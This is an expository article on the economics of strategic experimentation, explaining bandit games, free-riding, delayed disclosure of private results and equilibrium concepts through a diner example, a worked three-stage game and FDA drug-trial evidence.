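# Free-riding and delayed disclosure in games of sequential learning

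## The setting: learning from other players' trials

Games of strategic experimentation model several people or organisations who face the same uncertain option. Each can learn about it by trying it at some cost, and each can also learn from the others' attempts. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) give an example in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*. Two diners, call them Ana and Ben, have the same tastes and eat at the same restaurant. One dish has been on the menu for years, and both know how good it is. The other is new, and its quality depends on the chef. A very good chef sometimes cooks it almost perfectly, while a good one always makes an average version. Ana can find out which kind of chef is in the kitchen by ordering the new dish, watching what Ben orders, or asking him how it was.

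*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives examples with higher stakes. Health authorities in different jurisdictions must decide how many patients should get a new drug, which is either much more effective than the established one or little better than a placebo. Oil companies must decide how much effort to move from an old field to a new site that may be barren. Whoever tries the new option takes the risk, but everyone who hears the result can use it, so each has a reason to let somebody else go first.

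### The two-armed bandit

The underlying model for a single decision maker is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Bergemann and Välimäki (2008), in *Bandit Problems*, describe it as a model of someone who tries to decide well and to become better informed at the same time. These aims conflict because a gambler who explores unfamiliar machines gives up money she might have won on the machine that looks best so far. In the two-armed version, the player chooses at every stage between a safe arm, whose payoff she knows, and a risky arm, whose quality she does not. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended this to many players who face the same problem and can learn from one another.

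A simple form of the many-player game appears in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026). The safe arm costs nothing and pays nothing. The risky arm costs c each time a player uses it. Whether it is good or bad is determined at random once, at the start, and is the same for all players. A good arm pays m with probability λ on each use and otherwise nothing, while a bad arm never pays. The draws are independent, so Ana can have a run of bad luck with a good arm while Ben does not. All players start with the same prior probability p that the arm is good.

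In one example, the cost is 1, the payoff is 10, the success chance is 0.2 and the prior is 0.6. A good arm earns 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 per use on average, and a bad arm loses 1 every time, so a player who knew the arm's type would use a good arm and avoid a bad one.

A trial (most of the literature says "experiment") is one use of the risky arm by a player who does not yet know whether it is good. A success, here the payoff of 10, can happen only if the arm is good. A player who sees one therefore raises her probability that the arm is good to 1 and uses it at every stage from then on.

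Real evidence is rarely this clean, but modelers make this assumption because it makes the games much easier to solve. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) explain why in their survey of the field, *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*. Until a success arrives, the belief follows a path that players can work out in advance, and once everyone knows of a success, they have nothing left to learn from each other. In Bolton and Harris's own model, by contrast, payoffs are a noisy stream and beliefs continually drift up and down. In "bad news" models, a bad arm causes costly breakdowns at random times, so players grow more optimistic during a quiet spell, whereas they grow more pessimistic when the only possible news is a success.

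Players also prefer earlier payoffs to later ones. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a payoff one stage ahead counts for 0.9 of its size, a payoff two stages ahead for 0.81, and so on. Each player tries to maximize the expected sum of their discounted payoffs.

Ben's trials affect Ana only through what she learns from them. They do not use up the dish or change its price, and she receives no money when he succeeds. This effect is an information externality, and in its pure form it is the only link between the players. Bolton and Harris describe information in this setting as a public good, which players can use whether or not they helped produce it. In patent races and joint projects, by contrast, one player's success also directly changes the others' payoffs.

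### What a failed trial teaches

A failure is weaker evidence than a success, since a good arm fails most of the time too. Imagine 100 restaurants with new dishes, of which 60 have the very good chef. One order in each produces 12 successes, all from the 60, and 88 failures. Of those 88 failures, 48 come from restaurants with the very good chef and 40 from the rest. A diner who has just had a failure should therefore put the probability at 48/88, or about 0.545. The general formula is Bayes' rule. A player who held the belief p before a failed trial moves to

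p(1−λ) / [p(1−λ) + 1−p].

The numerator is the probability that the arm is good and fails. The denominator is the probability of a failure from either type of arm.

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of the probability that the arm is good to the probability that it is bad. After a failure, the probability that the arm is bad is (1−p) divided by the same denominator. The denominators cancel, so the new odds are p/(1−p) × (1−λ). Each failure multiplies the odds by 1−λ, which is 0.8 in the example. A prior of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, and the first failures lower them as follows.

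| Failed trials known to the player | Odds that the arm is good | Belief | Average gain from one more trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.600 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.545 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.490 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.768 | 0.434 | −0.13 |

Only the number of failures matters, not who had them or in what order, so two players who pool their results move down the table faster than either would alone. Suppose Ana and Ben both order the new dish on the first evening and both get an average plate. Each then holds the belief 0.490 if they know both results, or 0.545 if they know only their own. Keller and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where players can split their effort between the arms in continuous time. Without a success, the common belief falls at a rate proportional to the total effort that all players put into the risky arm.

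### Myopic and forward-looking players

A myopic player looks only at the last column of the table. She considers only the current stage, where a trial earns her pλm − c on average. She therefore makes the trial when p is above the myopic cut-off belief, c/(λm), which here is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5. Suppose she starts at 0.6 and sees only her own results. If her first trial fails, her belief falls to 0.545 and she tries again. If that trial also fails, her belief falls to 0.490 and she stops.

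A forward-looking player also counts future payoffs. At a belief of 0.490, she expects to lose 0.02 on the next trial, but a success would show her that the risky arm yields an average of 1 at every later stage. If the trial fails, she can return to the safe arm and lose nothing more. She is therefore willing to make some trials that a myopic player would refuse, and when playing alone she stops at a lower cut-off belief.

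When a player can learn from others, looking ahead can also give her a reason to explore less. If Ana expects that Ben will order the new dish tonight and that she will learn the result from him, she can have her usual dish and decide tomorrow whether to try the new one. Free-riding means exploring less because other players' trials will supply the information, and it can leave the group with too few trials. Ben's beliefs about the dish also matter to Ana because they determine whether he keeps exploring, so she may delay reporting a failure that would discourage him.

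How much of this matters depends on how long players stay in the game. In *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026) contrast their work with research in which every player arrives, makes one decision and leaves. Such players are myopic because they have no later decisions to consider, and a coordinator who knows more than they do can steer them by choosing what to recommend. Players who stay gather their own evidence and can base their later actions on how others have treated them. The paper's examples include hospitals that share trial data, drivers who feed a navigation system, and AI agents that write code or do research for different users and could share what they find.

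### What players see

So far the diners have either known each other's results or not. But a player's choice and its result are separate pieces of information, and others may see one without the other.

Keller and colleagues let all players see both choices and results. Everyone then holds the same belief at all times, so messages about results would be pointless. In Renault and colleagues' game, choices are public and results are private, so Ben sees that Ana ordered the new dish but not how it tasted. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that consumers often see what others buy but not how much they enjoy it. In other settings, people see results but not choices. Co-authors see each other's output but not the hours behind it, and a firm may know a competitor's profits but not its methods.

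The analysis is much harder when players see each other's choices but not each other's results. Ana's belief then depends on her own results and on what she infers from Ben's choices. His choices depend in turn on his own results and on what he infers from her choices. In 2016 Hörner and Skrzypacz still described this case as largely unsolved.

Renault and colleagues have their two players move in turn, at separate stages, and stress that separate stages are essential. The model allows no messages, but if players could switch arms at any instant, they could share their results by switching back and forth in a pre-arranged code while giving up almost no payoff.

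### What players can tell each other

Where results are private, players may still be able to report them, and a great deal depends on whether anyone can check the report.

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that does not itself lower the sender's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Heidhues and colleagues add it to the restaurant game by letting each player send a message at the start of every stage, before either picks an arm. Messages can be believable even though players are free to lie, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk*. In their example, a firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and a recruit, Sally, knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she gains nothing by lying and the firm can believe her, but if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her words carry no information.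 Even when honest talk would work, there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores every message.

Ana and Ben fall between the two versions of Sally. Both want to know the truth about the chef, but their interests conflict over who should bear the burden of finding out.

The other main assumption is verifiable disclosure, which means that a player can withhold a result but cannot fake one. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the idea to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It models verifiable disclosure by letting the informed party make any true statement, from the exact facts to one so vague that it rules nothing out. Audited accounts are verifiable in this sense. So are the rewards in Barnea and colleagues' model, where the environment could, for instance, attach a digital signature to each result. Players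 in that model can still hide results, and can lie about anything that carries no such proof.

In the classic models of disclosure, sellers can prove what they know, and a buyer assumes the worst about a seller who stays silent. Any seller with better than the worst news therefore discloses it, and the buyer learns everything. Ali and colleagues study cases where this fails because the informed party gains nothing from full disclosure. For example, a shopper who proves exactly how much she would pay can expect to be charged that amount. The argument is also weaker when the listener does not know whether there is any evidence to disclose, which is a natural situation in games of learning. If Ben cannot see what Ana ordered, her silence may mean that she tried the dish and had a failure, or that she never tried it. She can also stay silent tonight and still speak tomorrow.

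### Equilibrium

A strategy in these games is a plan that specifies, for anything the player might have seen, which arm to use and what to tell the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better on average by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs.

A game can have many such equilibria, and some are poor. Barnea and colleagues point out two poor ones in their own game. In one, every player explores alone and shares nothing. In the other, a single player explores and broadcasts everything while the rest contribute nothing. The group would choose neither, but no player can gain by deviating alone.

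Nash equilibrium also allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. Ben might plan to order the new dish for ever if Ana once fails to order it when she should. She could then learn nothing from his orders, and that prospect may be enough to keep her ordering the dish when she should. But if she skipped a turn after Ben had already had ten failures, he would not want to carry out his plan. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the plans themselves rule out. When all results are public, many authors restrict attention further to Markov perfect equilibria, in which players' choices depend only on their current common belief.

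When results are private, a player's best choice depends on what she thinks the others have seen, so the definition of equilibrium has to include beliefs. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal at every point given her beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The concept combines ideas from the three winners of the 1994 Nobel prize in economics. In the *Award ceremony speech*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited John Nash with the analysis of equilibria, Reinhard Selten with the notion of perfection and John Harsanyi with the analysis of games with incomplete information.

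The restaurant example shows how strategies and beliefs depend on each other. Ana tries the new dish on the first evening, and Ben, who has his usual, does not learn how it was. On the second evening she orders it again. If her strategy is to reorder only after a success, Ben should now be certain that the chef is very good. Had she gone back to the old dish, he should have lowered his probability that the chef is very good from 0.6 to 0.545. If her strategy is to order the new dish twice regardless of the result, her second order is no evidence, and his probability should stay at 0.6.

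Suppose Ben expects Ana to order the new dish twice whatever happens, but on the second evening she asks for the old one. He gave that event a probability of zero, so he can't apply Bayes' rule, which would require him to divide by that probability. He might conclude that she had a failure, or even that she had a success and is behaving oddly. The definition allows either belief, and whether Ana sticks to the plan can depend on which one she expects him to hold.

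## A three-stage game: why a player waits until the last stage

A game with two players and three stages can produce both free-riding and delayed disclosure, and it is small enough to solve by hand. The game below is an illustration and does not come from a published paper.

The game opens with a chance move that makes the risky arm good with probability 1/2 and bad otherwise. This is Harsanyi's way of representing a game in which players lack information. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, use the same construction under another name.

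1. Ana and Ben each make one free trial and see only their own result. A trial of a good arm succeeds with probability 1/2, and a trial of a bad arm always fails.
2. Ana may report her result. Ben then decides whether to make a second trial, which costs him k. Ana sees whether he makes it, but not how it turns out.
3. The players make any reports they have not yet made. Each then decides whether to invest, for instance by booking the restaurant for a large party. Investing earns 1 if the arm is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and staying out earns 0.

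Reports are verifiable, the players again affect each other only through information, and neither discounts the future. Ben has no reason to hide anything at stage 3, the last stage, so we assume he reports all his results then.

### What a second trial is worth to Ben

Imagine 16 plays of the game, 8 with a good arm and 8 with a bad one. Ben's first trial succeeds in 4 of the good ones, and he then knows all he needs to know. In the other 12 plays he has failed, and the arm is good in only 4 of them. If he invested in all 12, he would win 4 times and lose 8 times, so he stays out unless he learns of a success. The 12 plays divide like this:

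| Plays out of 12 | Arm | Ana's trial | Ben's second trial, if he makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | success | success |
| 1 | good | success | failure |
| 1 | good | failure | success |
| 1 | good | failure | failure |
| 8 | bad | failure | failure |

Ben earns 1 in each play where he learns of a success and 0 in every other play. So the highest k at which he tries again equals the amount by which trying again raises his chance of learning of a success. That amount depends on what he expects Ana to do.

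| What Ben expects | Chance of a success if he stops | Chance if he tries again | Highest k at which he tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana never reports | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Ana reports at the end whatever he does | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Ana has just reported a failure | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Ana reports at the end only if he has tried again | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If Ana never reports, Ben can learn only from his own trial, which succeeds in 2 plays out of 12. If she reports a failure at stage 2, he can rule out the two plays in which she succeeded. His second trial succeeds in one of the remaining ten.

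Now suppose that Ana will report at the end whatever Ben does. He can free-ride by keeping his money, and he will still hear of her success in 2 plays out of 12. If he tries again, at least one of them succeeds in 3 plays out of 12, so his trial adds only one such play. The chance to free-ride halves the most he will pay for a trial, from 1/6 to 1/12, which is even less than the 1/10 he would pay after hearing outright that Ana had failed. Delay alone does not create exploration in this game, because Ben has a reason to wait for the report if he can count on it.

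Ana's result and Ben's second trial are partial substitutes. Each is worth 1/6 to Ben on its own, but together they are worth 1/4 rather than 1/3, because both succeed in one play out of 12 and he needs only one success. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, reserve the word "substitutes" for pairs of signals in which each lowers the value of the other in every decision problem. These trials do not meet that standard. If a bad investment lost only 1/6, Ben would invest after one or two failures but not after three. After one failure, neither of the two further results could then change his decision on its own, but two more failures together would. Free-riding on a late report is strong in the present game because a single success settles whether he should invest.

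### Evidence from drug trials

A legal duty to publish results resembles a promise to report one's results regardless of what the others do. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues study a US Food and Drug Administration rule that in 2017 tightened drug firms' duty to publish clinical trial results. Their model has two firms and two periods, and a firm that waits sees the other's result with some probability. When the firms don't compete and their results are closely enough related, the model has an equilibrium in which each firm randomizes between starting early and waiting. In that equilibrium, a higher chance of disclosure makes an early start less likely.

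The data show a slowdown of this kind. After the rule, the share of completed Phase 2 trials (mid-stage tests in patients) with results published within 24 months rose from 68% to 78%, mostly because firms reported more failures. But the median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from about 700, and the share of Phase 1 trials that firms followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

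A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs, and these firms are also competitors. But firms were also less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, and this pattern appeared only from 2017. This finding is more telling because it is what we would expect if firms were waiting for results they knew were coming.

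Delayed disclosure can have the opposite effect when players lose something by waiting. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) considers people who put off investing in a new technology to learn from those who have already invested. The best policy in that model is to publish bad news at once and hold back good news, which speeds up adoption. People who wait for news there also postpone their investment, whereas Ben loses nothing by waiting because he invests at stage 3 in any case.

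### Making the report conditional

The last row of the table is different because Ben loses Ana's report if he stops, so he earns 0. If he tries again, he pays for one try but gets two results, his own and Ana's, and at least one is a success in 3 plays out of 12. He is therefore willing to pay up to 1/4 for the try.

Renault and colleagues use a similar comparison in their game without messages, where the cut-off belief for exploring balances the cost of one more trial against the value of two. Barnea and colleagues propose a mechanism that also makes disclosure conditional. Players first show one another which arm they used, and then share rewards only with those who used the agreed one. The order matters because a player who saw the rewards first could skip exploring, take the results and leave.

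Ana's condition is easy to apply because she sees whether Ben makes the second trial. If she could not see this, he might skip the trial and say that it had failed, and she would have to ask for proof.

### Why Ana waits after a failure

If Ana's own trial has failed, the table of 12 plays also describes her position, with the names swapped. She will invest only if Ben reports a success. He has a success to report in 2 of the 12 plays if he stops after a first failure, and in 3 if he tries again. His second trial is therefore worth 1/12 to her, and she pays nothing for it.

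Whether Ben tries again can depend on when she reports her failure. If k is below 1/10, he will try again even if he hears of her failure, so she gains nothing by hiding it. If k is above 1/4, he will stop either way. Between 1/10 and 1/4, he stops if she admits the failure at stage 2 but tries again if she withholds the report on the condition above. When k is 0.15, for example, withholding it raises her expected payoff from 1/6 to 1/4.

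Renault and colleagues describe the same motive in the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, where a player may hide that they have had no success so that the other keeps exploring. Their players cannot talk, so they hide a failure by continuing to use the risky arm, whereas Ana only has to keep quiet.

Ana delays her report because she looks ahead. If she were myopic, she would have no reason to time it, since her payoff at stage 2 is the same whatever she says. She might then mention her failure at once and, at a cost of 0.15, lose Ben's second trial without having considered that loss.

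### Why she must also wait after a success

If Ana has succeeded, she already knows that the arm is good. She will invest and earn 1 whatever Ben does, so she doesn't need his second trial. Announcing her success at stage 2 would save him the cost of that trial.

But if she always did so, Ben would infer from her silence that she had failed. He would rule out the two plays in which she succeeded, just as if she had reported the failure, and the highest cost he would bear would fall to 1/10. After a failure, Ana can keep him exploring only if he thinks she may be withholding a success.

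Partial silence gives a result in between. Suppose that a successful Ana speaks early with probability q. When Ben hears nothing, the 12 plays shrink to 12 − 2q, because he can discount that fraction of the two plays in which she succeeded. The plays in which a second trial and a late report would bring him a success shrink from 3 to 3 − 2q. The highest cost he will bear is therefore

(3 − 2q) / (12 − 2q).

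This is 1/4 if a successful Ana never speaks early, 2/11 (about 0.18) if she speaks early half the time, and 1/10 if she always does.

In the classic models of disclosure, a buyer assumes the worst about a silent seller, because a seller with a good product earns more when buyers know it. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, points out that this inference can fail when disclosure is costly. In this game reports cost nothing, and Ben knows that Ana made a trial, but the inference still fails because Ana, when she has good news, earns 1 whether or not Ben believes her. Heidhues and colleagues make the same point about their own game, in which a player who has succeeded, and could prove it, is willing to keep the proof to herself because the other's behavior no longer matters to her.

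### Why the report can come at the last stage

If Ana admits a failure at stage 2, she may lose the benefit of Ben's second trial. By stage 3 there are no trials left to influence, and her payoff depends only on her own investment, so she neither gains nor loses by telling Ben about a success or a failure. If another round of trials followed stage 3, Ana would again have a reason to keep quiet about a failure until that round was over. An infinite game has no last stage, so Heidhues and colleagues have their players agree on a date to wait for instead.

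Ana's condition is believable because she is indifferent at stage 3, so she is willing to report if Ben has tried again and to say nothing if he hasn't. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show how such a final stage can affect earlier play. They treat a repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game", and prove that the end-game can give players a reason to keep to an agreement in the earlier rounds if it has several equilibria with sufficiently different payoffs. The players can then settle on a good ending for those who have kept to the agreement and a worse one for anyone who hasn't. If the end-game has only one equilibrium, it ends the same way whatever happened before, so it cannot be used to reward or punish anyone.

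Their theorem is about repeated games, but the same logic applies here. In stage 3, Ana is willing either to report or to say nothing. The difference is worth 1/6 to Ben if he stopped after his first failure. The threat of losing that 1/6 raises the highest cost he will bear from 1/12 to 1/4.

The theory also doesn't predict which of the several equilibria at the last stage the players will choose, so Ana can gain by waiting but isn't certain to. Ben is indifferent at stage 3 as well, so he could threaten Ana in turn by telling her his results only if she reported hers at stage 2. When k is above 1/10, this gives another equilibrium, in which Ana reports at once and Ben makes no second trial.

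### A small cost of reporting

Suppose Ana has to spend 0.01 to write up her result. Among competitors the cost could be much larger, because a rival might use the result against her, but even 0.01 changes the outcome. At stage 3 she gains nothing from reporting, so she stays silent whatever Ben has done. Ben can work this out at stage 2, so he no longer expects a second trial to earn him her report. The most he will pay for the trial falls from 1/4 to 1/6, the value of his own trial alone.

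If Ana has failed, she would like to be able to make a binding promise. When k is 0.2, a second trial by Ben is worth about 0.083 to her, so she would gladly give up 0.01 to get it. But she has to give up the 0.01 after he has made the trial, when she no longer gains anything by keeping her promise. In Benoît and Krishna's terms, the end-game now has only one equilibrium.

The arrangement also fails if Ana cares even slightly about Ben's payoff. She will then tell him of a success by the end, even if he has refused to try again, so that he doesn't miss a good investment. He therefore loses nothing by refusing. A second trial helps him only if she has failed and he succeeds, which has a probability of at most 1/10, whatever he infers from her silence at stage 2. The conditional promise works only if Ana is exactly indifferent at the last stage, or if something outside the game makes her keep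 it.

### Too little exploration, or too much

Ben compares k with what he gains from the second trial, including the report that Ana releases in return. Ana already has her result, and sharing it doesn't reduce the pair's total payoff. If they share everything at the end, a blind second trial (one that Ben makes before he knows Ana's result) reveals a good arm in one additional play out of 12. Both players then invest, so the trial is worth 2/12, or 1/6, to the pair.

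When k lies between 1/6 and 1/4, Ben therefore explores too much. He pays more than the trial is worth to the two of them together, because he must run it to hear what Ana already knows. In 2 plays out of 12 she has already succeeded, so he pays k to learn something she could have told him for free.

A planner who cared about both players would have Ana report first and would ask Ben to try again only if she had failed. His trial would then succeed in one play out of 10 and be worth 1/5 to the pair. When k is between 1/6 and 1/5, a second trial is worth making after a reported failure, but not without knowing Ana's result. Heidhues and colleagues explain that such a planner never gains by hiding results, because the planner can always ignore information. Ana hides her result because, unlike the planner, she cannot tell Ben what to do.

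Without a planner, the choice is between the equilibria that the players can reach by themselves. The next table compares two of them at four costs. It shows Ana and Ben's combined expected payoff after Ben's first trial has failed, minus the cost of any second trial.

| Cost k | Ana reports her result at stage 2 | Ana reports at stage 3 only if Ben has tried again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.458 | 0.450 |
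| 0.15 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

At 0.05, Ben tries again even after a reported failure, so late disclosure only adds trials that Ana's success has made pointless. At 0.15, he would stop if she disclosed her result early, so late disclosure leads to extra exploration. That exploration is worth more than it costs at 0.15, but less than it costs at 0.20. At 0.30, Ben refuses to try again and Ana keeps her result to herself, so he misses a good investment whenever she has succeeded.

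Late disclosure leaves Ben worse off even at 0.15, where it raises the pair's combined expected payoff. When Ana waits instead of reporting early, her expected payoff rises from 0.167 to 0.25 and his falls from 0.167 to 0.10.

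## Free-riding when all results are public

Ana can choose when to report her result only because Ben does not see it. Suppose instead that they share a table, so each sees what the other orders and how it turns out. Neither can then withhold a result, so if they still explore too little, free-riding is the reason. This makes the case a benchmark for judging the effect of secrecy.

Bolton and Harris identified both free-riding and an opposing encouragement effect, in which a player explores more now because doing so leads others to explore later. If Ana's order turns out well, Ben may start ordering the new dish too, and she can then learn from his plates as well as her own. Exploring today gets her this extra information sooner. Whether the encouragement effect arises depends on how much a single success reveals.

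### When a single player should stop

In the running example, a trial costs 1, a success pays 10, a good arm succeeds with probability 0.2, the prior is 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.9. The game has no last stage.

Suppose that Ana is alone, holds the belief p and is thinking of making one last trial. The trial itself earns her 2p − 1 on average, because a good arm earns 1 and a bad arm loses 1. With probability 0.2p it succeeds, and she then uses the risky arm at every later stage. An average of 1 per stage, starting at the next stage, is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 today. The trial is therefore worth

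2p − 1 + 0.2p × 9 = 3.8p − 1.

This is positive when p is above 1/3.8, or 0.263, which is the single-player cut-off. It is enough to consider one trial at a time, because each failure makes the next trial look worse. If one more trial is not worth making, a longer series is not either. In general, with cost c, payoff m, success chance λ and discount factor δ, the formula that Heidhues and colleagues derive becomes

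(1−δ)c / [(1−δ)λm + δλ(λm−c)].

Six failures lower Ana's belief from 0.6 to 0.282, which is still above the cut-off, and a seventh lowers it to 0.239, which is below it. She therefore makes up to seven trials, whereas a myopic player would make two.

### What two players should do together

Now suppose Ana and Ben want to maximize their combined payoff, and both make a trial in every round until they give up. Each still earns 2p − 1 on average from their own trial. But a good arm now produces at least one success per round with probability 0.36, and a success is worth 9 to each of them, whoever has it. A round is therefore worth 2p − 1 + 0.36p × 9 = 5.24p − 1 to each player, so the cut-off falls to 0.191. After four rounds of failures the belief is 0.201, so they should play a fifth. If that fails too, the belief drops to 0.139 and they stop, after ten trials in total.

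They can do slightly better if one of them may sit out. Only one player bears the risk of a lone trial, but a success is worth 9 to each of them, so the pair should make it whenever 2p − 1 + 2 × 0.2p × 9 = 5.6p − 1 is positive, which holds down to p = 0.179. At 0.201 one trial is worth making, but a second at the same stage is not. The best plan is therefore four joint rounds followed by a single trial, for nine trials in all. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the best plan never needs more than one stage at which a single player explores, so the pair loses little by always exploring together.

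| Who decides | Cut-off belief | Trials if all fail | Chance of a success if the arm is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One myopic player | 0.500 | 2 | 36% |
| One forward-looking player | 0.263 | 7 | 79% |
| A pair, always exploring together | 0.191 | 10 | 89% |
| A pair, where one may explore alone | 0.179 | 9 | 87% |

Suppose 60 of 100 restaurants have the very good chef. Diners who give up after seven failures miss about 13 of those 60, while diners who give up after ten miss about 6.

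### The last trial

When each player maximizes their own payoff, the pair gives up after about as many failed trials as Ana would alone. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium with public results, if every trial fails, the total number of trials differs from the single-player number by at most one.

Their argument starts from the fact that exploration has to end. When the belief is below 0.179, a trial lowers the pair's combined payoff, so at least one player would expect a loss and would do better to use the safe arm for good. Enough failures will push the belief below that level, so some player makes a last trial.

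Suppose this is Ana. If she fails, nobody will explore again, so she cannot expect to benefit from later trials by Ben. She therefore decides as she would if she were alone, and goes ahead only if the belief is at least 0.263. If Ben is making a trial at the same stage, this threshold rises to 0.291, because she would learn as much from his success as from her own.

The players therefore would not complete the plan for five joint rounds. At the start of the fifth round the belief is only 0.201, so neither player would take part, and the fourth round becomes the last. It starts at a belief of 0.282, which is high enough to justify one trial but not two, so the players run seven trials in total. They also can't stop much earlier, because if both gave up at a belief above 0.263, each would be in the position of a single player, who would carry on.

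Randomizing does not avoid this. Below the single-player cut-off, a player would make a trial only if she expected somebody to explore again after it failed. The same is true of each later trial until the belief falls below 0.179, where nobody explores, so nobody explores below the cut-off at all. The total number of trials can exceed the single-player number only when both players happen to make the last trial at the same stage. It can fall one short only if the failures bring the belief exactly to the cut-off, which does not happen from a prior of 0.6. The equilibrium total in the example is therefore seven or eight.

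Free-riding can also cause long delays. After six failures, Ana expects to gain 0.07 if she makes the next trial herself. If Ben makes it, she expects to gain 0.51, because she has the same chance of learning that the arm is good, at no loss to herself. In one equilibrium, one of them makes the trial, as both expect. In another, each makes the trial with a probability of about 0.018 per stage, so they wait more than 25 stages on average for a trial that Ana would have made at once if she had been alone. Heidhues and colleagues call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in.

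The bound applies to every Nash equilibrium, including those with threats. Ben can threaten to stop exploring if Ana skips a trial, but once there has been a success she no longer needs his trials, and after the last failure he would stop anyway. The players can exceed the bound if results are private and no one shares them until an agreed date.

### Taking turns

Keller and colleagues had already found a similar limit in their continuous-time model. They look at Markov perfect equilibria, in which players respond only to the current common belief. If N players acted jointly, they would stop at the belief

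μs / [(μ+N)(g−s) + μs],

where s is the payoff rate of the safe arm, g is the average payoff rate of a good risky arm, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm produces successes. A larger group should therefore explore further. But in the symmetric equilibrium the players stop at the cut-off for N = 1, however many of them there are. Over the range of beliefs where they divide their effort between the arms, each player's expected payoff is also the same for any N, so free-riding cancels the whole benefit of having more people to learn from.

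The model also has asymmetric equilibria. Keller and colleagues prove that in no equilibrium do all players use simple cut-offs, each exploring until their belief falls to a chosen level and then giving up. Suppose Ben stopped early and Ana carried on alone to the single-player cut-off. While Ana explores alone, Ben gets the same information free, so he expects more from the game than she does. His gain is what her results are worth to him, and results from his own effort would be worth just as much. At somewhat more optimistic beliefs, that is more than he would give up by exploring, so he prefers to explore whatever Ana does. Ana expects less, because she will have to run the later trials herself, and once Ben is exploring she would rather rest. Ben therefore has to take a turn while Ana rests, before she takes hers.

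In the simplest two-player equilibria the players swap roles once, and in others they swap many times. As long as the number of swaps is finite, somebody makes the last trial and total effort is the same as for a single player. But when the players share the burden more evenly, both explore at the same time for longer, so they learn sooner and their combined payoff is higher. Even the most uneven of these equilibria gives a higher combined payoff than the symmetric equilibrium at beliefs where players in the symmetric equilibrium divide their effort.

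In continuous time, players can also alternate infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, so nobody ever faces a last turn. Total effort can then come close to the joint optimum, though the players still learn too slowly. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) regard these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time because they have no equivalent when players move in separate stages.

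### When exploring encourages others

Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect is missing from these results. Keller and colleagues explain that the effect requires both that Ana's trial make Ben more likely to explore later and that his later trials be useful to her. When one success resolves the uncertainty, only a success can make Ben more willing to explore, and after a success Ana has nothing left to learn from him. This reasoning depends on Ben seeing her results. If he sees only her choices, as in Renault and colleagues' game, she can still encourage him to explore.

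The effect also returns if a success is good news but not proof. Suppose the merely good chef also cooks the dish perfectly with probability 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the very good chef. A perfect plate then multiplies the odds that the chef is very good by four, which raises the diners' belief from, say, 0.25 to 0.57. Ben may now be willing to order the dish, and Ana, who is still unsure about the chef, can learn from what he gets.

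Keller and Rady (2009), in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, study a model of this kind, in which a bad arm also pays out sometimes, but less often than a good one. They prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one player keeps exploring at beliefs where a single player would have given up. Free-riding still prevents the group from reaching the joint optimum, and in no equilibrium do all players use simple cut-offs. In some equilibria with turn-taking, a player exploring alone even becomes better off as the belief that the arm is good falls, because each failure brings her closer to the point where the other player takes over.

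The encouragement effect also depends on impatience. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020), players do not discount the future, and the effect disappears while free-riding remains. This fits Bolton and Harris's account, in which players benefit from encouraging others because the others' information then arrives sooner.

### Punishing players who stop exploring

A Markov strategy does not depend on who has done their share, so Ben treats Ana the same way whether she has just made a trial or skipped one. Hörner and colleagues drop this restriction and let players respond to the whole history of the game.

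In these equilibria, everyone explores until beliefs fall to some low level, but if one player skips a trial, the others then explore only at the most optimistic beliefs. The threat works best if the player who skipped would then stop too, whatever the others' latest trials had shown. Skipping one trial would then end all exploration, so she weighs the cost of her own trial against the information from everyone's trials, as a planner would.

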